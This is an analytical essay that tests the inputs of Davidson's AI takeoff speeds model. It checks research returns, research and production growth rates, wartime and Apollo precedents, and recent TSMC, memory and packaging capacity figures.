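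Davidson sets growth in hardware research at 17% a year, slightly above most of the research expansions he looked at. He expects huge demand once developers consider training runs that cost a trillion dollars, and he thinks enough skilled people work in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three or four years. Growth below 8% would surprise him because many research fields have grown that fast without any emergency. Growth above 35% would also surprise him, because chip research is already a large field and would have to double in two years.

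To translate research into better chips, he uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on all the research done so far and each improvement is harder to find than the one before. The research returns, r, are the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative research doubles once. In terms of growth rates:

g(FLOP per dollar) = r × g(cumulative research)

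He estimates r by dividing past growth in FLOP per dollar by past growth in cumulative research. The answer depends on the period:

| Period | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in FLOP per dollar | r | Eventual growth in FLOP per dollar if research grows 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 121% |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 114% |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 73% |
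| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 88% |

Davidson uses r = 5.2, the value for graphics processors, which means that each doubling of cumulative research input doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. Discoveries still get harder in this model, because each successive doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, or 14% more when r = 5.2. The FTM also lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits, so returns get worse over time.

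With r = 5.2, 17% growth in annual research would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. The effect would be delayed because r applies to cumulative research, which responds much more slowly than annual research.

The cumulative total grows each year by that year's research divided by all the research done before. If annual research has always grown 5% a year, the total equals 20 years of research at the current level (1/0.05), and adding one more year raises it by only about 5%. When growth in annual research jumps to 17%, the next year's research is only slightly larger than it would have been, and the 20-year total hardly notices the change. The total approaches 17% growth only after the new research has come to outweigh the old:

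| Years after recognition | Annual research compared with the start | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4% | 44% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.8% | 61% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 14.3% | 74% |
| 20 | 30 | 15.7% | 82% |

These figures match Davidson's statement that cumulative growth passes 10% only after about eight years, and that FLOP per dollar takes more than ten years to reach its new growth rate. After 20 years, when annual research has grown 30-fold, its growth is still below 88% a year. For a takeoff that lasts a few years, the relevant growth rate is 26–44%. Using 88% in the effective compute identity from the start would add more than 60 percentage points of growth that the model doesn't predict.

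The delay also makes uncertainty about research spending matter less in the short run. After three years, FLOP per dollar grows 28% a year if annual research spending grows at Davidson's lower bound of 8%, and 59% a year if it grows at his upper bound of 35%. Those rates would eventually reach 42% and 182%.

Duplicated work makes the delay longer. The FTM represents it by raising each year's research to a power below one before adding it to the total. Suppose the power is 0.5, so doubling a year's research raises that year's contribution by 41%. The estimate of r must then double to 10.4 to fit the same historical data, and the eventual growth in FLOP per dollar stays at 88%. But the cumulative total equals 40 years of current progress, so it responds even more slowly. After five years, FLOP per dollar grows 34% a year, compared with 44% when the power is one.

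*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* questions this treatment. The FTM's adjustment is labelled a penalty for parallel research, but it applies to all research output, whatever produced it. An AI system that writes code for an existing team lets the team get more done without adding anyone who might duplicate work, yet the model would still discount the extra output as if the team had grown.

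### Software research

Davidson expects spending on software research to grow 25% a year, faster than spending on hardware research. Software spending starts from a smaller base, and he estimates it was already growing at least 20% a year before recognition. He would be surprised by growth below 15% or above 40%.

Davidson's estimate of r for software comes from the image-recognition result that Cotra used. It implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 52% a year, while research effort in computer vision grew about 20%. Dividing the two gives roughly 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because, like Cotra, he expects slower progress on transformative AI, and because he suspects that people measure progress mainly in the areas where it is fastest. But he notes that some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which would justify a smaller reduction.

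With r = 1.25, 25% annual growth in research produces 31% annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, which therefore doubles every 2.2 years. Each doubling takes 74% more research than the one before, and discoveries get harder much faster than in hardware.

The delay is much shorter, though. If software research has been growing 20% a year, the cumulative total equals only five years of research at the current rate, so new research soon makes up most of it. Recognition also raises that growth rate by only five percentage points. Algorithmic efficiency would grow 25% a year at recognition, 28% after three years and 29% after five.

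Davidson's figure of 20% for past research growth is uncertain, since the data for other fields of AI run as high as 42%. The effect of a higher figure would partly cancel out, because r, the returns to research, is past progress divided by past research growth. If research had been growing 40% a year, the same progress would imply an r half as large. The speed-up depends on how much faster research grows after recognition than before. In software, 25% is only a quarter more than 20%, so progress speeds up by about a quarter. In hardware, 17% is more than three times the past growth in cumulative research, so progress eventually more than triples.

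Recognition therefore does little for algorithms in this model, and the returns to research matter more than the growth in spending. Davidson varies r for software from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. If research grows 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows 20% a year at the lowest r and 125% at the highest. If r stays at 1.25 and research growth varies across his whole plausible range, from 15% to 40%, efficiency eventually grows only 19% to 50% a year. Astral Codex Ten compares his inputs with later figures, which show algorithmic progress of 200% a year, or 110% as a continuous rate. To match that with r = 1.25, research would have to grow 88% a year, more than twice the highest rate he considers plausible, so his value for r is probably too low.

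## What wartime production and crash research programmes show

Davidson bases his growth rate for chip production partly on munitions output in the Second World War, and his rate for hardware research mainly on US research budgets after the war. The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses both briefly. Davidson writes that munitions output mostly grew 20–45% a year in the countries he looked at, and as much as 80% a year in the United States, which started from a much lower base relative to its economy.

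### Munitions output from 1940 to 1944

Economic historians have comparable figures for all the main belligerents. Raymond Goldsmith compiled them in 1946, after heading the economics and planning division of the War Production Board, the US agency for industrial mobilisation. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reprints them. Goldsmith valued every country's weapons at US prices of 1944, so the figures measure real output. Converted to continuous rates, they give:

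| Country | Output in 1940 ($ billion) | Output in 1944 ($ billion) | 1940–41 | 1941–42 | 1942–43 | 1943–44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 110% | 149% | 64% | 10% | 83% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 69% | 41% | 41% | 29% | 45% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 53% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 11 | 62% | 33% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 0% | 35% | 46% | 23% | 26% |

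The averages agree well with Davidson's range, but they depend on the starting year, especially for Britain, which had barely begun to rearm in the late 1930s. If growth up to 1944 is measured from average output in 1935–39, the British rate is 44% a year and the US rate falls to 71%.

Aircraft deliveries confirm the growth rate for American munitions. According to the official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*, US factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, a growth rate of 69% a year. This count understates the expansion because trainers fell from 45% of deliveries to 8%, while deliveries of heavy bombers rose from 61 to 15,173. Deliveries of bombers and fighters had a growth rate of 81% a year, almost the same as munitions as a whole.

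Growth slowed sharply during the four years, which the averages don't show. US munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942 but rose only about a tenth in 1944. This was partly because the need for munitions fell. By the spring of 1944 the country was building more aircraft than it could use and began to cut production, according to *World War II*, a history of the industry on the GlobalSecurity site. But growth also slowed in Britain and the Soviet Union well before anyone could be sure of victory. The early years matter most for a takeoff that lasts about three years. From 1940 to 1943, output grew 27–50% a year outside the United States and 108% a year inside it. Davidson's model instead applies a constant rate of 22% until spending reaches a ceiling.

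Germany's experience is a reason to doubt that actors who understand the stakes will expand as fast as they can. Germany was already at war in 1940, yet its munitions output did not grow in 1941. Harrison explains that its strategy of short campaigns had not required full mobilisation, and that divided authority then hindered it. Output accelerated in 1943 and 1944, too late to catch up with the Allies. In later work, Harrison (2000) finds that Soviet industry mobilised faster than German industry and produced more of its weapons early in the war.

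Wartime budgets can also misstate growth in output when prices change. The official Soviet index of munitions output tracked the value of production, and munitions prices fell quickly during the war. Harrison (1990), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945*, concludes that the index grossly understated the growth in volume, and he built a new one from physical quantities. A chip shortage would raise prices, so AI budgets would overstate growth in the amount of hardware bought.

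### How the belligerents raised output

Workers and machines that had been idle produced some of the extra weapons. US national output grew by about half in real terms during the war, and Harrison calculates that this growth covered two thirds of the increase in war spending. American households also consumed more than before the war. British output grew by more than a quarter, which covered about half of the extra war spending that Britain financed itself.

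The Soviet Union had no such idle capacity. Its economy was already fully employed, and the German invasion cut its national income by more than two fifths between 1940 and 1942. Munitions output still more than doubled in those two years, because the government raised military spending from 20% of national income to 75%, partly with supplies from abroad. Idle capacity therefore made mobilisation much less painful but was not essential. If demand for chips exceeds supply, as Davidson expects, a chip boom would probably also have few idle factories to draw on.

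Military spending also rose to a much larger share of national income in all four countries whose budgets Harrison compares. In the US, the share, including supplies for allies, rose from 3% in 1940 to 54% in 1944. This 18-fold increase, which could not be repeated from that level, helps to explain why growth was so fast early on and why it couldn't last.

Davidson gives the American figure little weight because munitions started from such a small share of the US economy. But chips also start from a small share, with semiconductor revenue at about 0.6% of world output in his data. If a low base were all that mattered, the American rate would be the more relevant one. However, the United States also had large engineering industries whose machinery and workers could move into weapons production, and chipmakers have no such neighbouring industry to draw on.

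Government orders gave firms a reason to produce for the war. By mid-1942, the US government had issued war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941. It also paid for much of the new capacity. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, the government began an ambitious programme to invest in plant and equipment, partly because few private businesses outside aviation had made weapons before the war.

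Historians and commentators disagree about how much central direction contributed to the growth in output. The U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base* credits the War Production Board, which it describes as having supreme authority to convert civilian factories and allocate scarce resources. Harrison describes the first year's huge increase as almost entirely unregulated, with overlapping agencies competing against each other and against private firms. A coherent system took about 18 months to emerge, and the Office of War Mobilization took charge of overall policy only in May 1943. The output figures fit his account better, since growth was fastest in 1942 and had slowed considerably by the time the system was working properly.

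To expand chip production, a government or a group of AI developers could copy wartime orders by committing to buy several years of output in advance, or could pay for factories directly. Otherwise, a chipmaker would have to risk its own money on demand that might disappear before the factory opened.

Wartime rationing is harder to apply to AI. Britain controlled where people worked and how firms used materials, and it rationed most consumer goods. The United States controlled prices, wages and industrial materials but never forced civilians into particular jobs. The nearest equivalent for chips would be to switch production lines from phones, cars and personal computers to AI, which high prices could do without a government order. In Davidson's data, AI chips brought in less than 4% of the chip industry's revenue. Raising that share to half would have increased AI chip revenue 14-fold even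 if the industry as a whole hadn't grown, though many production lines can't make advanced chips. AI chips have since taken a larger share, so there is now less capacity left to switch.

During the war, Britain and the United States both completed some weapons plants that then stood unused because there weren't enough workers or materials to run them. Harrison considers these cases untypical, but points out that governments could have produced more weapons by putting the same effort into existing plants. Chip factories without enough engineers or specialised machines would waste money in the same way.

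Finally, factories hired many new workers, and output per worker rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) reported that employment in US airframe plants grew from 59,000 in January 1940 to 936,000 in November 1943. Women made up 40% of the airframe workforce by August 1944. Assembly lines divided the work into tasks that unskilled people could learn quickly, whereas an aircraft worker in 1939 had needed a wide range of skills. Each worker's daily output rose from 1.05 pounds of airframe in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds in July 1944, a growth rate of 31% a year. Learning alone would therefore have raised production substantially, but hiring contributed more.

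Chipmakers could repeat little of the wartime gains in aircraft production. The aircraft industry was moving from near-craft production to mass production, a change that brings large gains only once. Chip manufacturing is already highly automated mass production, and many of the workers it needs more of are specialists who take years to train.

### The refitting objection

Davidson lowered his munitions range for chips partly because wartime producers could refit existing factories.

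American aircraft production partly supports him. Five car companies or brands (Buick, Studebaker, Chevrolet, Ford and Packard) built 48% of the aircraft engines counted in a list of the main makers on WW2DB, a website on the history of the war. But Ford and a division of General Motors built less than 9% of the airframes by weight. Car companies were evidently much better at taking over work that resembled their own, and no other industry does work that closely resembles making advanced chips.

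However, the objection overstates how much wartime growth depended on old buildings. Floor space in US aircraft-engine factories grew from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million during the expansion, so nearly all of it was new to the industry, and much of it was in factories of unprecedented size. Engine output still grew enormously. The car companies mainly contributed managers, engineers and experience of precision manufacturing in large quantities. The lack of experienced firms to draw on is therefore a better reason to expect slow growth in chip production than the lack of convertible buildings.

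A broader set of cases comes from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report that compares production growth before and after sudden increases in demand. They give annual multiples, which correspond to these continuous rates:

| Product | Growth before the shock | Growth after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 22% | 103% |
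| US tanks, Second World War | 94% | 150% |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 28% | 65% |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 0% | 154% |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 0% | 53% |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 10% | 28% |

Synthetic rubber and artillery shells are especially relevant to chips. Synthetic rubber was nearly a new industry, and it took four years to build even with huge government funding. Its growth rate is high because it started from almost nothing. Artillery shells are an established product, and neither the United States nor the EU put its whole economy on a war footing to make more of them. Shell output still grew 53% a year, well above the top of the range Davidson accepts, but shells are far simpler than chips.

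Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, a demand shock multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which adds 34–79 percentage points to the growth rate in continuous terms. Adding that to the 20% growth Davidson expects in AI computing capacity before recognition would give 54–99% afterwards, compared with his 22%. But they offer the multiplier for robots, and they note that a robot's precision gears need micrometre tolerances and no clean room, while chips need nanometre tolerances. It would be a mistake to apply the full acceleration to chips, though Davidson's increase of two percentage points looks small next to all six cases.

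*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how fast robots and factories could multiply once AI can do nearly all cognitive work. Several of its arguments also apply to refitting chip factories, which it does not address.

They expect producers to begin by redirecting existing equipment towards robots, and to need new factories only when that equipment runs out. By then, they argue, better technology will have made factories cheaper to build. To estimate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself, they compare US manufacturing's annual output with the value of its buildings and machines. Output is about half that value, so capital would double in two years if all output went into making more of it, a continuous growth rate of 35%. They think skilled AI management could shorten the doubling time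 to about a year, a rate of 69%.

Davidson and Hadshar also explain why much faster growth would be expensive. A firm normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the stock of factories has to double within one year, that year's output has to cover the whole cost, so the factory adds about ten times as much to the price of each product. Rushed construction raises costs further. They expect these penalties to be small if doubling takes two years, so 35% annual growth seems achievable for manufacturing in general. The figure seems optimistic for chips, which need unusually expensive and complicated factories.

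The note suggests that AI could make up for the shortage of skilled people by watching workers through cameras and microphones, giving each of them specific instructions, and planning the work of whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, based on a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. If inexperienced people could do skilled work with this help, chipmakers could hire as freely as aircraft factories did in 1942. But this requires very capable AI, so the gain would come late in takeoff or after it, whereas Davidson's faster rate for chip production begins when AI can automate only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

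80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses the wartime analogy more freely, starting from how quickly car companies switched to making planes and tanks. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If car factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make more than 800 million robots a year. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that weight measures how hard something is to make, which would be badly wrong for chips and is doubtful for robots with dozens of motors and joints.

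In a LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one commenter recalled that US combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot production might rise from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. Official figures show slightly slower growth than he remembered. Deliveries of bombers and fighters rose eightfold in two years, 2.3-fold in the third and 1.4-fold in the fourth, a 26-fold increase over four years. His forecast would require a 100,000-fold increase in five years, and a reply pointed out that wartime production never kept up tenfold growth for that long.

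### Research budgets after the war

For hardware research, Davidson looks at how quickly the United States expanded research during and after the war, using inflation-adjusted figures. The table also shows each budget's total growth and how large chip research would become if it grew by the same factor. Davidson puts chip research at about $70 billion a year and global research at about $2 trillion.

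| US research budget | Period | Growth rate | Total increase | Chip research after the same increase, as a share of current world research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1950–62 | 15% | 6-fold | 21% |
| Civilian | 1950–66 | 17% | 15-fold | 53% |
| Space | 1954–66 | 36% | 75-fold | 263% |
| All federal research | 1937–53 | 11% | 6-fold | 20% |

Davidson calls the last figure "sketchy". Even if it is accurate, it averages over the late 1930s, the war, demobilisation and the start of the Cold War, so growth could have been much faster in several of those years. He also suspects that US research as a whole grew more slowly than the civilian rate of 17%.

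Space research could grow 75-fold because it began as a very small field. If chip research grew 75-fold, it would absorb more than twice the world's current research budget. Davidson sets an upper bound of 35% on growth in chip research partly because even space research, from its small base, grew no faster than about 36%.

Growth in established fields is much slower. Davidson takes a range of 2–10% a year from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper that measures research effort in several fields. Semiconductor research grew only about 10% a year, even in its early decades. At his central rate of 17% after recognition, a mature field would therefore grow at the pace of a postwar boom.

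This is less demanding over a short takeoff. Three years of growth at 17% would raise chip research from $70 billion to about $117 billion, and the extra $47 billion is a little over 2% of current world research spending. Three years at the space rate of 36% would raise it to about $206 billion, or 10% of the world total. The size of the field becomes a severe constraint only if such growth continues for a decade or more. In the first few years, the harder problem is whether physicists and materials scientists from other fields can do useful work on chips.

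Spending is also an imperfect measure of growth in research. The inflation adjustment corrects for prices in general, so if researchers' salaries rise faster than other prices, the adjusted budget grows faster than the amount of research it pays for. Postwar governments were competing for a limited number of trained scientists, so research may have grown more slowly than the rates in the table.

Scientists can change subject much faster than budgets can grow. The near hundredfold rise in covid-19 papers between January and June 2020 corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 1,100% a year. No budget could grow at that pace for long. A 100-fold increase in chip research would cost $7 trillion a year, three and a half times what the world spends on all research. Paper counts also exaggerate the increase in research, since a virologist who switched from influenza to covid added to the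 total without doing any more research.

The episode may be a better guide to AI software than to chips. Many of the scientists who turned to covid could keep their existing laboratories, data and statistical methods. A programmer or mathematician who has access to computing power can switch to AI algorithms with similar ease. A chip researcher often needs time on scarce equipment before testing an idea in silicon. Yet Davidson expects recognition to speed up software research much less than hardware research. If AI research responds as covid research did, software research should respond sooner, and perhaps by more than he assumes.

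### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion between 1942 and 1946. Yearly spending rose from almost nothing in 1942 to a little over $900 million in 1944, about 0.4% of GDP. Apollo ran from the early 1960s to the early 1970s. Its yearly budget rose from about $160 million in 1962 to a peak of about $3 billion in 1966, again close to 0.4% of GDP. That is a growth rate of roughly 73% a year, twice Davidson's figure for space research in general. By 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, the budget had already fallen by about a third.

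AI forecasters have used such projects mainly to judge how much a country might spend on one goal. Cotra drew on past megaprojects when she capped the largest training run at 1% of US GDP, about two and a half times the peak share of either programme. That cap isn't necessarily too high, because neither programme shows the most the United States could have spent. In 1944 the country devoted about half its national income to the war.

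If recognition came in 2030, the 20-fold burst in Davidson's model would raise spending on the largest training run from $4 billion to $80 billion in about three years. That is 0.4% of a US GDP of $20 trillion, the value implied by Cotra's ceiling of $200 billion. The Manhattan Project reached that share in about two years and Apollo in about five, so the initial burst in Davidson's model has a precedent in both size and speed.

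Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into building and running plants, which makes it a better comparison for chip factories than for research. No existing factory could have been refitted to produce plutonium. The army chose the site at Hanford in Washington State in early 1943, and the first large reactor there was running by September 1944. Plants for a new technology can therefore be built very quickly when a government gives them absolute priority. But the project needed only a handful of plants and could accept almost any cost per bomb. A chip expansion would require building at similar speed at many sites, with suppliers in several countries, and selling the output at a price AI developers could afford.

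## What past chip-industry expansions show

The weapons and synthetic rubber of the Second World War were far simpler to make than advanced chips. Growth rates from the chip industry itself avoid that difference, but they come from years when chipmakers expanded for ordinary commercial reasons and few investors expected AI to automate most cognitive work. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these continuous rates:

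| Measure | Period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 2012–20 | 6% |
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 2018–20 | 18% |
| TSMC revenue | 2011–21 | 14% |
| TSMC revenue | 2019–21 | 29% |
| TSMC capital expenditure (capex) | 2018–22 | 35% |
| TSMC employees | 2009–20 | 8% |
| AI chip market | Not stated | About 30% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the 2–5 years one takes to build | None | 14–35% |
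| Research spending at ASML | 2016–21 | 17% |
| Research spending at Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% |
| Research spending at Nvidia | 2005–21 | 14% |
| Research spending at TSMC | Not stated | 4–5% |

The dates given for the 18% figure look wrong. According to trade statistics, world chip sales fell about 12% in 2019, when memory prices slumped, and were still below their 2018 level in 2020. The figure may describe the rebound to 2021. The error would not affect Davidson's 22% for chip production, because he left industry revenue out of that average.

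### How much revenue growth comes from higher prices

Revenue overstates growth in output when chips become more expensive. Davidson responds that TSMC's capital spending grew even faster than its revenue, which suggests that the company was adding capacity and not just charging more.

Capex can grow faster than capacity. TSMC planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022, the last year of Davidson's capex series. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC throws down a 40b 44b gauntlet* notes that the chip industry needed increasing investment for each dollar of sales. ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, wasn't producing measurably more of them. Chipmakers were spending more on other kinds of equipment, according to SemiAnalysis. The 35% growth in capex is therefore good evidence that TSMC was expanding, but its capacity probably grew more slowly.

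More recent accounts allow a rough check. TSMC reported in its *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* that revenue in US dollars rose 35.9% in 2025. It expects another 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). As continuous growth rates, these are 31% and 36%. Over the same two years, TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from about 56% to between 66% and 67%. These figures imply that production costs grew only about 22% in 2025 and 19% in 2026.

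If the cost of processing a silicon wafer had stayed constant, wafer output would have grown at those lower rates, which are close to Davidson's 22%. But wafers for newer generations of chips cost more to process, so output may have grown even more slowly. Fuller factories and better productivity have the opposite effect because they cut the cost of each wafer.

Revenue is an even worse guide to output in memory chips. Asia Tech Feed's *Semiconductors Outlook H2 2026–2027* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that prices will rise in 2026 by 125% for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and by 234% for NAND, which stores data. In *Semiconductor market value*, techstock01 attributes the higher revenue forecasts mainly to prices for memory chips and mainly to the number of chips sold for logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC, which makes logic chips, has been more restrained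 about prices. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said customers could not survive if he raised prices four- or fivefold.

### Growth at the expense of other firms and products

A single company can grow by winning customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Davidson acknowledged that this might make TSMC's growth rates too high to represent the industry. This matters less now because Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Even if it took all its rivals' business, its output would rise by only a ninth. Its growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore close to that of the world's advanced chip production, which makes it better evidence than the 14% and 29% growth rates in Davidson's data.

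AI chip production can still grow by taking manufacturing capacity from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, tripled in 2024, and TechInsights' *Five Key Trends for Compute in 2025* expected it to double in 2025. TSMC's total revenue grew far less. The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026.

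Davidson was probably right to attribute most of the AI chip market's 30% growth to displacement, but displacement can last a long time. If AI chips keep growing 60% a year while all advanced logic grows 22%, the AI share will rise 38% a year, from 12% in 2025 to half in just under four years and to everything in less than six. AI chips could therefore grow almost three times as fast as Davidson assumes throughout a short takeoff that began soon. If recognition came in 2034, as in his central forecast, AI chips would have no other advanced logic left to displace.

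AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which had no comparable room in 2025. HBM is stacked memory chips that supply data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic chips, and TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS. Epoch AI finds that the same four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, so further growth depended on new capacity.

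TSMC added packaging capacity very quickly. Epoch AI puts its CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, a growth rate of about 79% a year. That is almost twice the highest rate Davidson considered plausible for chip production. But packaging started from a small base and is much cheaper to expand than wafer production. TSMC budgeted 10–20% of its 2026 capex for packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items combined, and 70–80% for advanced manufacturing processes.

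Memory makers can divert ordinary memory production to HBM, which leaves less for other customers. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* reports that AI data centres are using up memory and manufacturing capacity, and that the resulting price rises have already affected smartphones and laptops.

### Research spending at individual firms

Davidson uses research budgets at ASML, Nvidia and TSMC as evidence of how fast hardware research grows when a company's products are in high demand. He considers them weak evidence for a growth rate of about 20%.

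Research spending at individual companies has the same problem as TSMC's revenue, because a growing company can hire its rivals' engineers. ASML and Nvidia increased research spending 17–19% a year between 2016 and 2021, while spending across the whole industry grew only 4–5% a year. Nvidia's research budget was also small, at about $4 billion in 2021 compared with about $70 billion for the industry, so its 19% growth added only about one percentage point to the industry's growth rate.

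Nvidia's rate also depends on the period. The figures of 14% for 2005–21 and 19% for 2016–21 imply just under 12% for 2005–16. The later rate may be better evidence of how a chip designer responds to strong demand, but it covers only five years.

TSMC is the exception. If its research spending grew only 4–5% a year while its capex grew 35%, the company responded to strong demand mainly by building factories. The comparison is uncertain because Davidson gives no dates for the research figure. Still, it suggests that recognition might increase chip production much more than research, whereas Davidson expects both to surge.

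### Factory construction time

Davidson's assumption that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one holds only if the industry starts one new factory for every existing one. If it starts k new factories for every existing one and each takes T years to build, the growth rate is ln(1 + k)/T:

| New factories started | 2 years to build | 3 years to build | 5 years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
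| One for every four existing | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| One for every two existing | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| One for each existing | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| Two for each existing | 55% | 37% | 22% |

Growth depends as much on how many factories companies can build at once as on how long each takes to build. Davidson's 14–35% covers only the third row, where an industry that takes three years to build a factory grows 23% a year. If that industry had only enough engineers, machines and money to start one new factory for every four existing ones, it would grow 7% a year.

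Wei, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, puts construction time at two to three years, so Davidson's upper limit of five years seems too pessimistic for an experienced company. TSMC's latest schedule is even shorter. 张 (2026) writes in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 results call, that TSMC will add another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. The company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide.

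A new generation of chips takes much longer. Wei says TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Companies can therefore copy an existing factory design fairly quickly, but a newcomer that hasn't mastered the technology can't catch up by spending more.

Cost limits how many factories a chipmaker can build at once. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* estimates that each new TSMC factory costs roughly $30 billion. TSMC's 2026 capex budget of $60–64 billion would pay for about two if the company bought nothing else. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion.

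Chipmakers may find it harder to increase staff than budgets. TSMC's workforce grew 8% a year while its revenue grew 14%, and Davidson would be surprised if output could grow 30% a year for very long unless hiring sped up. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, also identifies skilled labour as the main limit on manufacturing over the coming decade, and concludes that the world's cumulative computing capacity is unlikely to exceed 10^36 FLOP by 2034.

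That limit allows very fast growth. Davidson reports Lohn's estimate that the world's stand-alone graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year in the early 2020s. From that level in 2022, world capacity would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year to reach a cumulative 10^36 FLOP by 2034. Epoch AI finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a staff shortage on this scale would not rule out the present pace.

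Growth rates also don't show the delay caused by construction time. Wei expected TSMC's 2026 capex to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. In the FTM, chip production starts growing faster as soon as recognition occurs, although the installed stock of chips responds more slowly. A real factory ordered at recognition would open two or three years later, which in Davidson's central forecast is around the time AI reaches 20% automation or in the year after.

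Until new factories open, chipmakers have to get more out of existing ones. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre process, and its factories can share work between generations. This qualifies Davidson's claim that manufacturers cannot refit factories for cutting-edge chips, since they can when the old and new processes are similar, though they then make fewer older chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant factory upgrade takes about two years, so refitting a factory may not be much quicker than building one.

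### Which shortage limits supply

According to Epoch AI, packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 because AI designers already used nearly all of both. In July 2026, Wei said that packaging supply was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's most advanced wafers also remained in short supply.

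The packaging shortage will probably last through 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of packaging capacity of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. If capacity rose steadily between those levels during 2027, it would average about 167,000. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand of about 180,000 a month that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Other packaging companies could fill a gap this small, and DIGITIMES expects demand for similar work at two of them to rise 5.5-fold. Buyers could then face a shortage of wafers or memory instead.

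Easing the shortage of advanced wafers depends mainly on factories due in 2027 and 2028. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, before its new factory in Tainan does. Gartner expects the memory shortage to ease only in late 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, did not commit either way when asked whether chips would still be in short supply at the end of 2027, but he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

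Chipmaking equipment could also limit expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that some tools now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, and that by July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. That same month, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Building a factory takes much longer than eight months, so equipment deliveries would delay TSMC's growth only if they slipped much further.

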